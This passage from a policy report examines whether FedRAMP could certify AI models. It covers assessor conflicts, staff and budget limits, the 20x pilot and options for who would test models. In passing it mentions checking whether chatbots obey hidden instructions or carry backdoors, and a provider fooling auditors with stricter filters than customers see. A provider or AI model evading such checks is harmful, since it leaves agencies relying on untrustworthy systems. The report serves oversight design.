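At least one gap in the information mattered. In 2025 Justice officials learned from ProPublica that Microsoft used engineers in China to service sensitive government systems. Microsoft acknowledges that its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, though it says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

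### Leverage once agencies depend on a product

The GCC High dispute was about encryption and documents, so it is poor evidence of how well FedRAMP would test a model. It does show that reviewers have little leverage once agencies depend on a product, because refusing GCC High could have forced whole departments to move their email.

AI services may be heading the same way. According to Will, FedRAMP wrote that services with pilot 20x certifications, such as ChatGPT, "have already seen wide-scale usage across government". *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the discounted AI tools that companies offered agencies in 2025 with the "free" security upgrades that Microsoft offered a few years earlier, and warns that such deals have hidden costs. If FedRAMP introduced a model check next year and a popular chatbot failed it, officials would face much the same choice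 as in December 2024.

Agencies can usually replace a chatbot more easily than an email system, at least until they have built their own software around a particular model. Each new version also gives reviewers another chance to object, provided they see it before the old one is withdrawn.

### Assessors whom providers pay

A provider chooses and pays its own assessor, and an assessor that finds too many problems may lose the client. The incentive to overlook problems could be stronger for model tests, because only a few companies make the leading models.

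According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms that assessed GCC High, Coalfire and then Kratos, admitted privately in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such concerns confidentially. Dudley and Burke report that this revealed problems the government might never have heard about, though it also undermined the point of having independent assessors. Kratos stands by its recommendation of GCC High and denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the plan but gave some of its assessors more training.

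GSA denies that the arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It wants assessors to put problems in their formal findings. FedRAMP's current guidance asks them to report where a safeguard failed, lacked support or remained in dispute, and they must verify that the provider has not changed the meaning of their summaries. Under those rules, an agency considering GCC High should have been able to read that the evidence on encryption was incomplete. But the provider still pays the assessor, and in February 2026 FedRAMP dropped a proposal to require reporting of assessment costs.

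The same guidance calls for technical judgment and tests on the running service, but it does not require assessors to show any skill in testing AI. A firm could therefore assess a chatbot without employing anyone who had ever tried to manipulate one. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* described the assessor's purpose in the 20x pilot as validating the information the provider presents. An assessor with no AI experience would probably struggle to notice which tests the provider had left out.

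Even a skilled assessor can be misled. The Justice Department has charged a former Accenture employee with hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. A dishonest AI company could show assessors its model behind stricter filters than its customers get.

### Staff, budget and caseload

FedRAMP is a small program. In October 2025 it reported that its funding had fallen from about $24 million in fiscal 2024 to about $11 million in 2025. Its staff fell from 80 in January 2025 to 20 in July, then rose to 28 by the end of September. For fiscal 2026 it had about $10 million, nearly all for salaries and contractors, and planned to grow to 43 people. It may not have reached that number, since the government had a hiring freeze and FedRAMP (2025) called hiring and keeping qualified staff its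 "single biggest risk".

MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026* describes a plan to bring in security engineers, which might help. But the temporary absence of FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, was another strain. GSA put him on leave around the start of August 2026 over comments about veterans' hiring preference and reinstated him later that month, as Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave*.

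Meanwhile, the caseload has grown quickly. FedRAMP completed 131 Rev5 authorizations and 13 under 20x in fiscal 2025, after just over 350 in the program's first 13 years. In July 2026, it sent a test message to providers and received replies for 652 services and none for 10 (FedRAMP, 2026). That is about 15 services for each of the 43 people FedRAMP hoped to employ.

FedRAMP cleared its backlog partly by changing the purpose of its final review. Reviewers used to try to eliminate all risk, but now they concentrate on whether agencies have the information to make their own decisions. That is a sensible way for a small team to handle hundreds of services, but it leaves less room to examine any one of them in depth.

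By a rough calculation, money would limit model checks more than staff would. If ten certified AI services each replaced their strongest model every four months, FedRAMP would have 30 models a year to check. If each check took 480 hours, the time FedRAMP had spent on GCC High by October 2023, the work would occupy about eight people full time, or nearly a fifth of the planned staff. One proposal for research centers implies a cost of $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. At that cost, FedRAMP's whole budget for fiscal 2026 would pay for roughly 3 to 14 evaluations.

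### What 20x makes easier

Supporters of FedRAMP can reply that GCC High went through the old system, which relied on long written descriptions. A Rev5 security plan often runs to 800 or 1,000 pages. Teuscher (2025), in *Automating the RMF*, describes leading several submissions to the first 20x pilot, which had 51 specific requirements. His team collected most of its evidence automatically from its cloud systems and submitted it as a machine-readable file. The work took only one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and reused evidence from earlier audits.

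Teuscher also found that a provider did not have to meet every requirement perfectly, because the aim was an accurate and continuing picture of risk. That would suit tests of manipulation, which a provider could run automatically on every new version, publishing the success rate each time. FedRAMP would first need to clarify its definition of reliable telemetry, which excludes anything that generative AI produces, including the model answers these tests would record.

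This account comes from one participant, who had previously worked for a company that sells compliance software. His account shows that the new process can be cheap, but not that it finds more weaknesses than the old one. Automation also needs something definite to measure, such as whether a server encrypts its connections, and no script can confirm that a model has no backdoor.

A stronger argument is that FedRAMP makes rules quickly. According to its changelog, it opened its proposal on incident reporting for comment on April 8, 2026, announced the outcome on June 3 and released the new rules on June 24. That took eleven weeks, whereas CMMC, whose outside assessments the Defense Department suspended in July, took nearly six years to reach its final form. If researchers developed a good test for tampering, FedRAMP could probably require it within a year.

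FedRAMP also has some power over companies that want federal customers. In July, Waterman argued that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Under the new rules, providers are expected to mitigate serious flaws within two to four days if attackers can reach them from the internet. FedRAMP also moved to revoke the certifications of the ten services that ignored its test message.

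However, it is much easier to revoke the certificate of a company that doesn't respond to emails than one that a million civil servants rely on. Agencies can also weaken the incentive to get certified early. In July, the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that a company can win a cloud contract without already being certified, Edwards (2026) reported in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*.

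### The draft requirements for Class D

Class D, whose 20x requirements FedRAMP is still drafting, would be a natural place to introduce model checks. In its September 2026 outline, FedRAMP proposed five additions:

- six months at Class C without corrective action, once the pilot is over
- infrastructure that is itself certified at Class D
- no third-party resources within the assessment below Class B
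- more help for agencies that review the service
- new Key Security Indicators on assurance engineering, automation, availability, and foreign ownership, control or influence

Two of these could affect models indirectly. The limit on third-party resources would exclude a service that sends prompts to an uncertified developer's API, though perhaps not one that runs its own copy of that developer's weights. The indicators on foreign influence might lead an assessor to ask who controls the company that trained the model. But the outline does not call for testing a model or protecting its weights. It mentions AI only to explain that the AI services FedRAMP prioritized earlier need a full Class C certification before joining the pilot.

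The detailed draft that followed on October 15 could have gone further than the outline. The comment period closed on November 19, according to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open*, so the requirements were still proposals then.

The pilot would suit an experiment with model checks. FedRAMP limited it to ten participants and wanted at least three agencies to authorize a service during it. FedRAMP also plans temporary assignments with agencies, which could bring in a few people who know how to test models. But the pilot may include few AI companies, because applicants needed a full Class C certification before December 1, and at the start of November only Perplexity had one.

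### Three ways to organize the work

FedRAMP could do the checks itself, each agency could do its own, or a separate body could test models and have FedRAMP record the results.

| Who tests | People | Access | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Specialists in testing models, on its own staff or at assessment firms | The running service, plus the weights for backdoor scans | Existing law probably covers tests of the service, but less clearly a developer's research cluster |
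| Each agency | Testers at every agency | Queries to the service, and the agency's own documents and tools | OMB's memoranda and GSA's contract clause already provide a basis |
| A separate body | A specialist laboratory, and a few people at FedRAMP to record its results | Weights and unreleased models, under agreements with developers | Developers can volunteer now; requiring a result would take a new FedRAMP rule |

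FedRAMP already has the packages, the assessors and a route to every agency. Its statute concerns "security assessments of cloud computing products and services", according to the provision on the FedRAMP Board, a group of up to seven senior officials that advises on the requirements. That wording fits a test of whether a certified chatbot obeys hidden instructions fairly well, but it does not fit a research cluster that never serves a customer. Congress could clarify what the statute covers if it renews it, as Representative James Walkinshaw urges in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*. FedRAMP would still need to find the specialists, and it has had trouble filling the jobs it already has.

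Leaving the checks to agencies requires the least new law but the most people. Two testers at each of the two dozen major agencies would total about 48, more than FedRAMP's entire planned staff, and those testers would still lack access to the weights. Dudley and Burke found that agencies often don't have the staff to review even an ordinary cloud package thoroughly. But agencies still have to test their own setups, no matter who else tests the model.

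A separate body looks like the best choice for checks that need the weights, especially if the government, not the developer, pays for it. FedRAMP's part would be small enough for its present staff. It could require each package to include the tester's report, and have the assessor compare hashes to confirm that the service runs the tested model.

The arrangement would fail if the reports were too secret for agencies to read, or if they arrived late. FedRAMP now lets providers add a model and notify agencies up to ten business days later. FedRAMP would have to require the report before a new model replaced the old one to give reviewers the leverage they lacked with GCC High.
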